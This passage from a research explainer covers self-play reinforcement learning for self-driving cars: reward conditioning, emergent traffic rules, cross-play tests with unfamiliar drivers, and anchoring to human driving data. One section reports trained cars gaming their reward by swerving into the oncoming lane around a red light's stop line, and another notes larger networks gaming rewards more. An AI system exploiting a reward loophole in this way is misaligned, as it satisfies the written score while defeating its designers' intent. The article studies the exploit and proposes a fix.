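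One network controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. If all of them had wanted exactly the same things, each would have learned to deal only with drivers like itself. The researchers avoided this with reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, every agent draws its own set of reward weights $C$, and the network receives those weights as an input along with its observations $o$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

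$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[J_C(\pi(\cdot \mid o, C))\big],$$

where $J_C$ is the expected return under the weights $C$. An agent knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities it can't see. Some of them are likely to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic.

| Reward term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
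| Collision | Hitting another road user, plus 0.1 points for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Road edge | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Strong acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Facing along or against the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | Distance from a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
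| Forward speed | Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 |
| Time | Each moment of the trip, except when stationary | 0.000025 |

After training, a designer can make the same network drive cautiously or aggressively by setting the weights. A car with a low weight on red lights is more likely to run them, and one with a low weight on lane direction will make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. The preferred position in the lane also varies by up to half a metre to either side and affects which lane the car chooses.

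Reward conditioning lets a designer who has the right reward terms compare driving styles before deciding how much weight to give each term. But it can't supply a missing term. None of the terms measures splashing, so no choice of weights will make the taxi slow down for a puddle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that best match an ideal recorded driver. This would add some information about people, but only about trade-offs between things the reward already measures.

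### What Gigaflow rewarded and what emerged

Gigaflow's reward includes much of the traffic code. It directly penalises running red lights, driving against the direction of a lane, leaving the road and reversing. The paper's main text also lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the formula in its appendix covers only red lights. The map provides the direction of each lane, and some training maps were mirror images of others, so the cars practised driving on both sides of the road.

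The designers also had to time the traffic lights so that drivers got more reward by stopping than by running them. Like most learning algorithms, Gigaflow's discounts later rewards, here by 0.1% for each 0.3-second step. For example, if a driver faces a 0.3-point penalty for running a red light and expects rewards worth 3 points from the rest of its trip, waiting 10 seconds reduces those rewards by about 0.1 points, so it stops. Waiting a minute would reduce them by about 0.54, so it would run the light. The researchers therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training, and found that the trained cars also waited at the longer red lights they sometimes met in tests.

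The cars also learned skills that had no reward term of their own. They learned to merge alternately from two lanes into one, to sort out which car goes first at roundabouts and at junctions without lights, to wait for a gap before turning across traffic, and to clear occasional gridlocks. These skills took a great deal of practice. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway, and every car had to merge into the remaining lane. After 100 million steps of training, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only those on the right got through. Cars in the leftmost lane still failed at times after 10 billion steps, and all the cars got through reliably only after 100 billion.

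The reward needs no term for merging because a failed merge is bad for both drivers. A driver who blocks another car risks a collision or a jam, but loses a second or two by letting it in.

### Scores without human driving data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three driving benchmarks without further training. They compared it with the best earlier systems, each of which specialised in one benchmark.

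| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The Waymax result is especially striking because Waymax uses recordings of real traffic and the network had never seen human driving. The researchers reviewed the network's 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios and judged that it could have avoided only five. CARLA is a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads, since Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's.

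These scores are less informative about road rules. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, and the researchers' own Waymax score covers only progress, collisions and leaving the road. CARLA checks for both red-light and stop-sign violations, and Gigaflow committed very few of them.

In a separate test, the cars drove among copies of themselves and averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The researchers cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But they had made the test easier than training. Every car was set to drive cautiously, made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and treated itself as 10 cm larger on each side. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The smallest vehicles were 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so the test included nothing the size of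 a pedestrian or a bicycle.

Gigaflow's crash penalty is low relative to its other rewards. The most cautious driver loses about 4.4 points for a collision at 50 km/h, no more than it gains by reaching four or five waypoints. The cars still rarely crashed, presumably because a skilled driver among cautious copies of itself seldom has to choose between a waypoint and safety. This supports the point that a reward only needs to rank the best behaviour correctly.

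### Testing the rules in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* because they hope to put a self-taught car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained simulated drivers on a detailed map of the city, with 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 m by 200 m. Pedestrians crossed the road along fixed paths and didn't react to the cars.

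The reward gives a car 0.25 points for each waypoint. It penalises hitting another vehicle, hitting the edge of the road, crossing a red light's stop line, and accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s². Small rewards encourage the car to stay near the centre of its lane, face along the road and keep moving. The reward has no term for giving way and no penalty for driving over the line at a stop sign. The researchers wanted cars to stop at those lines only when somebody else had priority, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

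Reward conditioning produced the intended variety of drivers. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions. One careless driver was often enough for a collision. Pairs with at least one such car made up only about 19% of all pairs but had 49% of the collisions.

Sisask and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Deep Sets network similar to Gigaflow's. Both got much lower CARLA driving scores than Gigaflow.

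| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer often failed to finish its routes, and it lost many points at red lights and stop signs. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so those collisions don't explain the gap.

The researchers watched 110 of its red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. These cases arose because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently. CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction when the light changes, but the training simulator penalised a car only for touching a red line.

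In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane. The simulator draws each stop line across only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can drive around the end of it. The researchers had set the red-light weight to its maximum of 1, so the penalty for crossing the line was at full strength. Facing the wrong way also reduces the reward, but only by about 0.025 points per tenth of a second under the published formula. A one-second detour therefore loses about a quarter as much reward as crossing the line. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

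They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger. The cars had therefore mostly learned to avoid the collisions that stop signs are meant to prevent, but had not learned to stop at the signs.

### Who gave way

The researchers then built scenarios on the Tartu map to test whether the Transformer followed particular rules. In 128 of them, a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It changed lanes before turning in all but one, though for left turns it did so only one to three seconds beforehand.

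In another 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if neither had changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, the opposite of what the law requires. The researchers then reran the scenarios with the stop lines hidden from the cars. This changed which car gave way in only one scenario, where the car on the side road yielded when the line was hidden but not when it was visible. The cars were clearly coordinating, but there is no evidence that they used the stop lines to do so.

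When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the researchers counted the car as yielding in 85% of scenarios, but that included 71% in which it drove across behind the pedestrian and only 14% in which it stopped before the crosswalk. In the remaining 15%, it drove across in front of the pedestrian.

The difference between 14% and 85% depends on what counts as yielding. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. Without one, they had to judge the scenarios by hand, so there are only dozens of them, and they can't simply add a reward for yielding. They suggest that cars could learn such behaviour from human driving instead.

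### Which rules emerge

These results suggest that a rule tends to emerge when following it increases a driver's own reward, and emerges unreliably when it mainly protects somebody else or when another rule would work just as well. Merging, keeping a safe distance and waiting for a gap all protect the driver who does them. Stopping for a person at the kerb delays the driver and mostly benefits the pedestrian. Giving priority to the main road is partly arbitrary, because giving it to the side road would prevent collisions equally well.

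Gigaflow fits this reading but barely tests it, because the skills that emerged all benefit the driver and the reward already covered many of the rules that might not have emerged otherwise. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also didn't report whether cars on a main road got priority or whether drivers stopped for people waiting to cross.

In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the cars learned to obey traffic lights even though the signals were arbitrary. All the drivers benefit from having some rule for taking turns, and only the choice among possible rules is arbitrary. Self-play produced a rule, but the researchers had to find out which one, as with left and right in the traffic game of Lerer and Peysakhovich.

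This doesn't explain why the cars in Tartu ignored the stop lines, which could also have settled who goes first. A likely reason is that they received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so they could coordinate without the lines. In the earlier experiment, cars with good sensors likewise relied less on traffic lights. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors to their simulator. If this explanation is right, their cars should then start to use the stop lines, though they might learn that the car behind the line goes first instead of giving way.

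A map can settle an arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, before training begins. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow, and reports that left-hand driving emerged in it. A policy trained only on American maps drove about as realistically in Singapore, where people drive on the left, as one whose training had included Singapore. But the map stores the direction of every lane, the reward penalises driving against it, and the cars started from recorded positions. The paper itself concludes that the policy follows the lanes it finds and has not memorised a side. The system also penalises running stop signs and red lights, so those rules don't have to emerge on their own.

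Pedestrians are the hardest case for this reading. The cars in Tartu stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians, though they weren't rewarded for it. That is too few to rely on, but it seems to be more than purely selfish drivers would stop for. The cars may have stopped out of caution. Pedestrians in training never reacted to cars, so a person at the kerb might walk out whatever the car did. The policy also doesn't observe whether an object is a person or a vehicle, so a habit of avoiding vehicles could carry over to people.

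It is easy to find a selfish reason for almost any behaviour after the fact, so removing the collision penalty would be a better test. With reward conditioning, the researchers could easily set the collision weight to zero and rerun the crosswalk scenarios on the same network to see whether the car still stopped. None of the three studies reports such a test.

### Size, training and the other cars

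The Tartu networks might have been too small or had too little practice. Each has about 600,000 adjustable parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets model on 630, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow's cars still had trouble merging from the far lane after 10 billion steps, or about 95 years of driving. By that measure, the Transformer stopped training before such skills would have become reliable. More training could well reduce its wrong turns and failures to finish routes.

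Some evidence counts against this explanation. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that model size made little difference. The Deep Sets model had 11 times as much practice as the Transformer but scored much better on only one of the three sets of CARLA routes. However, the two networks also process their observations differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

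Stop signs could help decide between the explanations. Gigaflow's car almost never ran one on CARLA, while the Transformer often did. If Gigaflow's reward penalised running stop signs, as the paper's main text states, that penalty would easily explain the difference. If it penalised only running red lights, as the appendix indicates, stopping at signs may have emerged from Gigaflow's larger scale, which would be evidence that such rules can emerge without a specific reward. Sisask and colleagues also noticed this conflict between the main text and the appendix but couldn't resolve it.

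The red-light detour is also puzzling. Gigaflow appears to have modelled its lights and its penalty in much the same way, yet its car committed very few violations, so this reward doesn't always lead to this exploit. In the motorway experiments, larger networks gamed the reward more, but here the smaller network did. The two systems trained on different maps, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

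More training or a larger network can't be expected to establish a rule that doesn't affect the reward, such as whether the main road or the side road goes first. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together with a network slightly larger than Gigaflow's. They still warn that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the reward and simulator leave them out, though they present this as a limitation of their system and didn't test it directly. They also doubled a car's collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian, rather than relying on consideration for pedestrians to emerge.

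The other learners may also matter less than these experiments suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with a self-play policy that also controlled up to ten vehicles around it. In both cases, the remaining traffic was recorded or rule-based. The self-play policy received twice as many training updates, but its average score was similar and it had no consistent advantage. A good reward and reasonable traffic may therefore be enough for much of what benchmarks measure.

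Chang and colleagues did find a benefit from training with partners that also learn. On 80 difficult scenarios, many involving close encounters with other road users, their full system scored 67.5, while a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenarios, the gap was 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the full system's partners were also more varied.

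Neither comparison measured whether the cars shared rules for taking turns. The clearest evidence that other drivers matter for such rules still comes from the intersection, where the traffic light was no help to a car driving alone.

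## Do self-taught drivers cope with drivers unlike themselves?

Simulated cars can learn to take turns at an intersection by practicing with one another. A copy of the same policy may brake where a different driver would not, so testing the policy only with copies of itself can't show how it handles other drivers. Researchers therefore use cross-play testing, in which they train a policy with one population and test it with another.

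Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of policy $i$ when the drivers around it follow policy $j$. $S_{ii}$ is the self-play score, and $S_{ij}$ with $j \neq i$ is a cross-play score. If $S_{ij}$ is much lower than $S_{ii}$, policy $i$ may depend on its usual partners, or traffic $j$ may be harder for every policy. One way to tell is to measure how much other policies' scores change between the same two kinds of traffic. If policy $i$ loses 13 points and the others lose 5 each, about 8 of the 13 points are probably due to unfamiliar partners.

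Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with such partners without practising together first. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) lists the card game Hanabi among its standard tests. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two teams can each play well and still fail when their players are mixed, because they read the same hint differently.

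### Two experts who can't play together

The clearest early case comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play on a version in which players can't talk. Players write their orders at the same time, and one army can support another's attack only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Allies who can't talk therefore need shared habits about who attacks and who supports.

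DORA first learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, where it needs no allies. It averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck, even though they could practise against it beforehand. It was still beatable because training only approximates an equilibrium. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit DORA won more than 85% of its games against it.

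The researchers placed one program among six copies of another, so if all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%. SearchBot and the weaker DipNet had both learned from human games.

| One player | Six other players | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
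| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot's 1.1% doesn't show that DORA is simply the stronger program, because DORA scored below average among SearchBots. DORA beat the average among DipNets, but scored less than half as much as SearchBot did in the same seat. The most informative comparison is in the last two rows, between two runs of the same method with different random seeds. Each version did badly among copies of the other, and a difference in strength can't explain both results. A program that the researchers trained first on human games and then by self-play scored 36.3% among SearchBots.

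### A driving test with strangers

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues introduced a similar test for cars, called BehaviorBench, in May 2026. A planner, the policy under test, controls one car. The researchers choose what controls the other vehicles:

- Rule-based drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps them in their lane and sets their speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead.
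- Human-imitating drivers use SMART, a model that learned from recorded traffic and reacts to the other road users.
- Replayed humans repeat their recorded trajectories and react to nothing.
- Self-play drivers are copies of the self-play planner.
- Reward-conditioned drivers have weights that make them aggressive, normal or cautious.

Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recordings, and the simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs.

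The scenes come from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Most existing tests are so easy that a car can do well by following its lane and checking for collisions, so the researchers looked for 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. They ranked scenes by a score based on measures such as how many other vehicles crossed the car's recorded path, how sharply it braked or steered near them, and how long it spent less than three seconds from a collision. They halved the score if the car didn't need to turn or change lanes.

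The score for each scene is

$$\text{Score} = (1 - C)(1 - O)\,G \times (0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}).$$

$C$ is 1 if the car causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. A failure on any of these makes the whole score zero. The other terms range from 0 to 1 and measure how smoothly the car drives, how well it lines up with the lane and how closely it keeps to the lane's centre. The results below are average scores multiplied by 100.

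The main self-play planner's reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The planner scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 48.5 among human-imitating drivers, 46.7 among rule-based drivers and 38.8 among replayed humans. Even the best score is low because the car drives roughly. Among its copies, it reached the goal in 96.9% of scenes, but its comfort score was about 25 out of 100. Its reward had no term for comfort, and training among copies of itself did not make up for that.

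Part of the drop comes from the traffic. Two rule-based planners and a planner that used SMART each scored 5 to 6 points higher among self-play drivers than among rule-based ones. The self-play planner scored 13 points higher, but in proportion to their lower scores, the other planners gained about as much. Collisions give a clearer comparison, and the table shows the share of scenes in which each planner caused one.

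| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Human-imitating traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Rule-based (PDM) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Human-imitating (SMART) | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

All three planners crashed least among self-play drivers, who seem to be good at getting out of the way. In rule-based traffic, the self-play planner's collisions rose eightfold, but SMART's also quadrupled, so unfamiliar partners don't fully explain the rise. Human-imitating traffic gives better evidence that unfamiliar partners matter, because there the self-play planner caused nine times as many collisions as it did among its copies, while the other two planners caused only slightly more than they did among self-play drivers.

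The 21.2% figure for replayed humans overstates how often the self-play planner would hit real drivers, because a recorded driver can't brake when a car pulls out in front of it. The rule-based planner caused far fewer of these collisions, but it also had fewer chances to hit anyone because it rarely got going. It reached its goal in only 21% of the scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play planner.

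These results suggest that the self-play planner relied on other drivers to avoid it. If it cuts across the path of a copy of itself, the copy can brake or swerve, but a rule-based driver reacts only to the vehicle ahead, and a recorded driver doesn't react at all. Sisask and colleagues also list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the failures of their Tartu cars.

The planner caused collisions in 5.9% of scenes with cautious drivers, but only 0.9% with aggressive ones. The aggressive drivers were more like the planner, with a collision weight of 0.2 against its 0.5, while the cautious drivers had a weight of 3. But SMART showed the same pattern, with collisions in 15.3% of scenes with cautious drivers and 1.7% with aggressive ones, so cautious drivers may be harder for any assertive car to handle.

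### More practice and a fuller reward

Distelzweig and colleagues then checked whether more training would eliminate the problem. They trained the planner for 100 billion steps, or about 320 years of driving, and tested versions saved along the way. The rate of at-fault collisions stayed near zero throughout when the planner drove among its own copies. The rate was about ten times higher among rule-based drivers, and it did not steadily fall with training.

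Gigaflow trained for about 30 times as many years with a much larger network, so this experiment can't rule out an improvement at that scale. But nothing in the measurements suggests that further training would have brought one. More self-play gives a car more practice with cars that drive as it does, and these cars had little left to learn from one another about avoiding collisions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with their fuller reward, which includes comfort and lane keeping and a higher penalty for collisions. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic widened, though *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* does not establish why. The result separates the problem of an incomplete reward from the problem of unfamiliar drivers. Adding terms to the reward can teach a car more about good driving, but if all its training partners have that same reward, it still doesn't learn how to handle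 drivers unlike itself.

The researchers' remedy was a hybrid planner. At each step, the rule-based planner PDM produces 15 candidate trajectories and predicts whether each would lead to a collision, leave the road or fail to make progress. If at least one passes, the car follows the best. If none does, the hybrid planner takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second and picks the one with the highest score.

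The hybrid scored 48.5 among rule-based drivers, 54.1 among human-imitating drivers and 41.7 among replayed humans, 2 to 6 points better than self-play alone. It did no better than self-play alone among self-play drivers, and it still caused collisions in 14.6% of scenes with replayed humans. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the program picks actions with the same formula that the benchmark uses to score them. The extra knowledge about comfort and lanes comes from the people who wrote that formula.

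All of this concerns cars trained with a fixed reward. Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's reward conditioning, which gives each driver different priorities, as an effective but resource-intensive solution. But they used reward-conditioned policies mainly as traffic, and tested them as planners only among rule-based drivers.

### Training among many kinds of road user

Two systems from the company Applied Intuition train with more variety than Gigaflow did, and neither learns from demonstrations of human driving. The first is TerraZero, which Wu and colleagues released in July 2026. Each driver has its own reward weights and size, and its acceleration, steering and top speed can range from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard values. Traffic density and signal timing also change between episodes. The simulator hides the destination from about 30% of the vehicles, so they have to drive sensibly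 without one.

TerraZero also includes road users that don't learn. Some follow the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and may switch modes during an episode. Others use a planner like PDM. TerraZero also adds parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks, and pedestrians who may cross outside a crosswalk. Wu and colleagues include them partly to keep the learners from adapting only to one another.

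TerraZero scored much higher than the simple self-play planner in BehaviorBench. On InterPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes with hazards such as roadworks and jaywalkers, TerraZero scored 70.9, compared with 42.1 for the self-play planner and 63.7 for the best earlier system. On nuPlan's more ordinary scenes, TerraZero scored 94.2 and the self-play planner 67.2. The two systems also differ in their networks and rewards, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of varied partners.

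The benchmark scores also provide little evidence of how TerraZero copes with unfamiliar drivers, because the reactive cars in both benchmarks follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and TerraZero's car had trained among such drivers. Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to training scenes that resemble the test. That is a good reason to train on roadworks and jaywalkers, but it makes the score weak evidence of how the car would handle road users its designers didn't anticipate. Wu and colleagues cite BehaviorBench's published results but did not run TerraZero against its range of drivers.

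In another, more relevant test, Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on five sets of maps and tested each on several cities, with every other vehicle repeating its recorded trajectory. The policies' average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the randomisation, but every policy in the comparison was trained with it. The test therefore shows that the choice of training maps mattered little, but not what effect varied partners had.

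The second system is SHRED, which Chang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has three kinds of road user (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists), each with its own way of moving and its own reward. Within each kind, agents differ in size and reward weights, and vehicles and cyclists also differ in handling. As in Gigaflow, an agent observes only its own settings. SHRED was also tested on InterPlan, where it scored 67.5 on 80 difficult scenarios, so it drove among the same kind of rule-based cars.

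Chang and colleagues also used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The test compares 32 simulated eight-second continuations of each scene with what happened in the recording. Copies of the policy control every road user, so this isn't a cross-play test. It is still relevant, because a car that copes with its copies is more likely to cope with people if the copies behave like people.

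SHRED scored 0.721 for realism, while a leading model that imitates recordings scored 0.752. When all road users had the same rewards and the same way of moving, SHRED's score fell to 0.686. Some loss of realism was to be expected, because the uniform version made cars and bicycles move like pedestrians and gave pedestrians a reward meant for cars, so the drop is weaker support for variety than it seems. Replacing recorded starting points and destinations with random ones had a smaller effect, raising the score from 0.711 to 0.721.

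SHRED also uses some human data. The researchers matched the sizes of road users to Waymo's recordings, and set the limits for comfortable acceleration so that only a few percent of recorded driving would exceed them. They acknowledge that agreement with recordings doesn't prove that behaviour is valid, and they haven't tested the policy in real traffic.

There is some direct evidence that separately trained driving policies can be compatible. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested a self-play method called NOMAD by mixing policies from different random seeds, as Bakhtin and colleagues had done with DORA. It also tested the policies among replayed recordings of human drivers. NOMAD's advantage persisted in both tests. Driving may leave less room for incompatible habits than Diplomacy, since the map already determines, for example, which side to drive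 on. But policies from different seeds share a reward and a simulator, so they may also share habits that differ from those of human drivers.

### Who chooses the variety?

A designer has to decide what should vary, and more variety isn't always better. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) produced an unusually diverse population of partners for Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. An agent trained with this population coordinated worse with partners it hadn't trained with. Across several measures, diversity did not reliably predict how well agents would coordinate.

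Varying the surroundings may work better than varying the partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single policy across a vast range of kitchen layouts, without a population of partners. The policy cooperated better with both unfamiliar agents and people than policies trained with varied partners did. This is probably because a fixed routine fails when the kitchen keeps changing, so the agent has to pay attention to what its partner is doing. TerraZero's changing roads might have a similar effect.

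A designer can also automate the search for difficult partners. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, rewarded half of the cars for putting nearby cars in situations where the policy was uncertain, while the other half learned to drive safely among them. Scores rose from 97.97% with ordinary self-play to 99.12% on nuPlan, and from 78.03% to 82.39% on another dataset, without further training on either. The method finds situations where the policy is uncertain, but it cannot favour those that human drivers are likely to create.

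Other researchers build knowledge of people into the training partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) limits its partners' perception and movement, based on research on human physiology. These partners behaved somewhat like real players but did not vary in all the ways real players do. Agents trained with them did as well as the best alternatives when paired with other artificial agents, but had yet to be tested with people.

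Training with varied drivers can therefore replace some knowledge of people, mainly what a car needs to avoid collisions. A car that has met slow, fast, hesitant and stubborn drivers has less reason to expect everyone to make way. It can also adapt to a local habit if its training included that habit and the other driver reveals it in time. But this training doesn't show which habits are usual in a particular town, and a designer who has never heard of Pittsburgh's early left turns is unlikely to include them in it.

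Even a designer who includes the right kinds of driver has to decide how common each should be. Suppose a taxi gains 0.1 points by pulling out in front of another car and loses 2 if they collide. Pulling out is worthwhile if the other driver brakes with a probability above 95%. The taxi's copies brake 99% of the time, so in pure self-play it learns to pull out. Now the designer adds stubborn drivers who never brake and whom the taxi can't recognise until it is too late. If they make up a share $m$ of the traffic, the taxi should pull out only if

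$$0.99\,(1 - m) > 0.95,$$

which means that $m$ has to be below about 4%. With 3% stubborn drivers the taxi pulls out, and with 5% it waits. If the designer chooses 5% and nearly all real drivers would have braked, the taxi will hold up the traffic behind it for no reason. If the designer chooses 3% and one real driver in ten doesn't brake, it will crash. To choose well, the designer needs to know how often people brake, and no amount of self-play can provide that number.

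## How much human driving does self-play need to fit in with people?

Recordings of real traffic can show how often other drivers brake, which is the number the taxi's designer lacked. Teaching a car to drive purely by imitation takes a great many recordings. A car can instead learn mostly through self-play, with a small set of recordings used to keep its habits close to those of people.

### How an anchor works

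The designer first trains a policy to imitate human drivers, a method called behavioural cloning. For each moment of a recording, a program works out what the driver's car would have observed and which action would have moved it to its next recorded position. A network learns to predict the action from the observation, and this network becomes the anchor policy, $\tau$. The designer then freezes the anchor and trains a new policy, $\pi$, by self-play. The new policy receives its usual reward, minus a penalty when its choices differ from the anchor's.

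The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For an observation $o$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

The fraction is how many times more likely the anchor is than the new policy to choose action $a$. The divergence averages the logarithm of that fraction over the actions the anchor would choose. It is zero if the two policies agree exactly, and large if the new policy almost never does something that people often do. Training then minimises

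$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o))\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which is lower when the return is higher. The average is over the situations that the new policy itself gets into, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, training is plain self-play, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is close to imitation.

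Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers slow down for the puddle, and that driving through gains the taxi $g$ points. If the puddle is a single decision and the taxi slows down with probability $q$, it should choose the $q$ that maximises

$$(1-q)\,g - \lambda\left[0.8\log\frac{0.8}{q} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{1-q}\right].$$

With $\lambda = 0.075$ and a gain of 0.01 points for driving through, the taxi does best by slowing down about 78% of the time. It still soaks the queue about one time in five because people do, but without the anchor it would never slow down. If driving through gained a whole point, it would slow down only 6% of the time. The anchor therefore has most influence where the written reward is nearly the same for either choice, as it is for many courtesies that delay a driver by only a second. Where the anchor reproduces a dangerous human habit, a large collision penalty can override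 it.

Some researchers swap the two policies and use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, which penalizes the learner more for doing things people rarely do. If the anchor reverses once in a thousand decisions and the new policy reverses half the time, the original divergence is 0.69 and the swapped one is 2.76.

### From Diplomacy to the road

Lerer and Peysakhovich used a similar mixture of reward and imitation in their traffic game, where self-play learned which side to drive on from a few examples. Examples can also lead self-play to an equilibrium it would rarely find on its own. In another of their games, a player gets 1 point for reaching a plant, while two players who reach a stag together get 5 each, but a player who reaches it alone gets nothing. Hunting is therefore a poor choice while the other player is still learning. Plain self-play never led to joint hunting, but a learner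 that had observed a moderate number of moves by hunters often learned to hunt.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues applied the idea to Diplomacy, where the self-taught program DORA had done badly among human-like players. When self-play only started from a policy that imitated people, the program's predictions of human moves got worse as training went on, so the researchers kept an anchor in place throughout. Their program, Diplodocus, modeled other players as varying in how closely they followed human habits, but chose its own moves with a low $\lambda$. This allowed it to predict human play without copying human mistakes.

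Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. They came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its two versions had average scores of 26% and 27%, about twice DORA's 13%.

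Diplomacy has a complete score, so the human games only had to supply knowledge of how people play. But a driving reward leaves out things people want. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, gave simulated cars one point for reaching their goal and removed them from the scene if they crashed or left the road. The researchers left out terms for safe distances and traffic rules, hoping an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving would teach the cars both.

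In 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers, the cars guided by the anchor collided 14.7% of the time, compared with 27.3% for plain self-play. The anchor alone collided about as often as the cars it guided, but it reached its goal in only 44% of cases, compared with 76% for those cars. Self-play also corrected some of the anchor's faults. Noise in the actions recovered from the recordings took more than 12% of cars off the road, but the trained cars left the road only 2–4% of the time in the training scenes.

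The cars fitted in better with recorded traffic, but these results don't show that the anchor had filled the gaps in the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky said it was unclear whether the penalty could do that.

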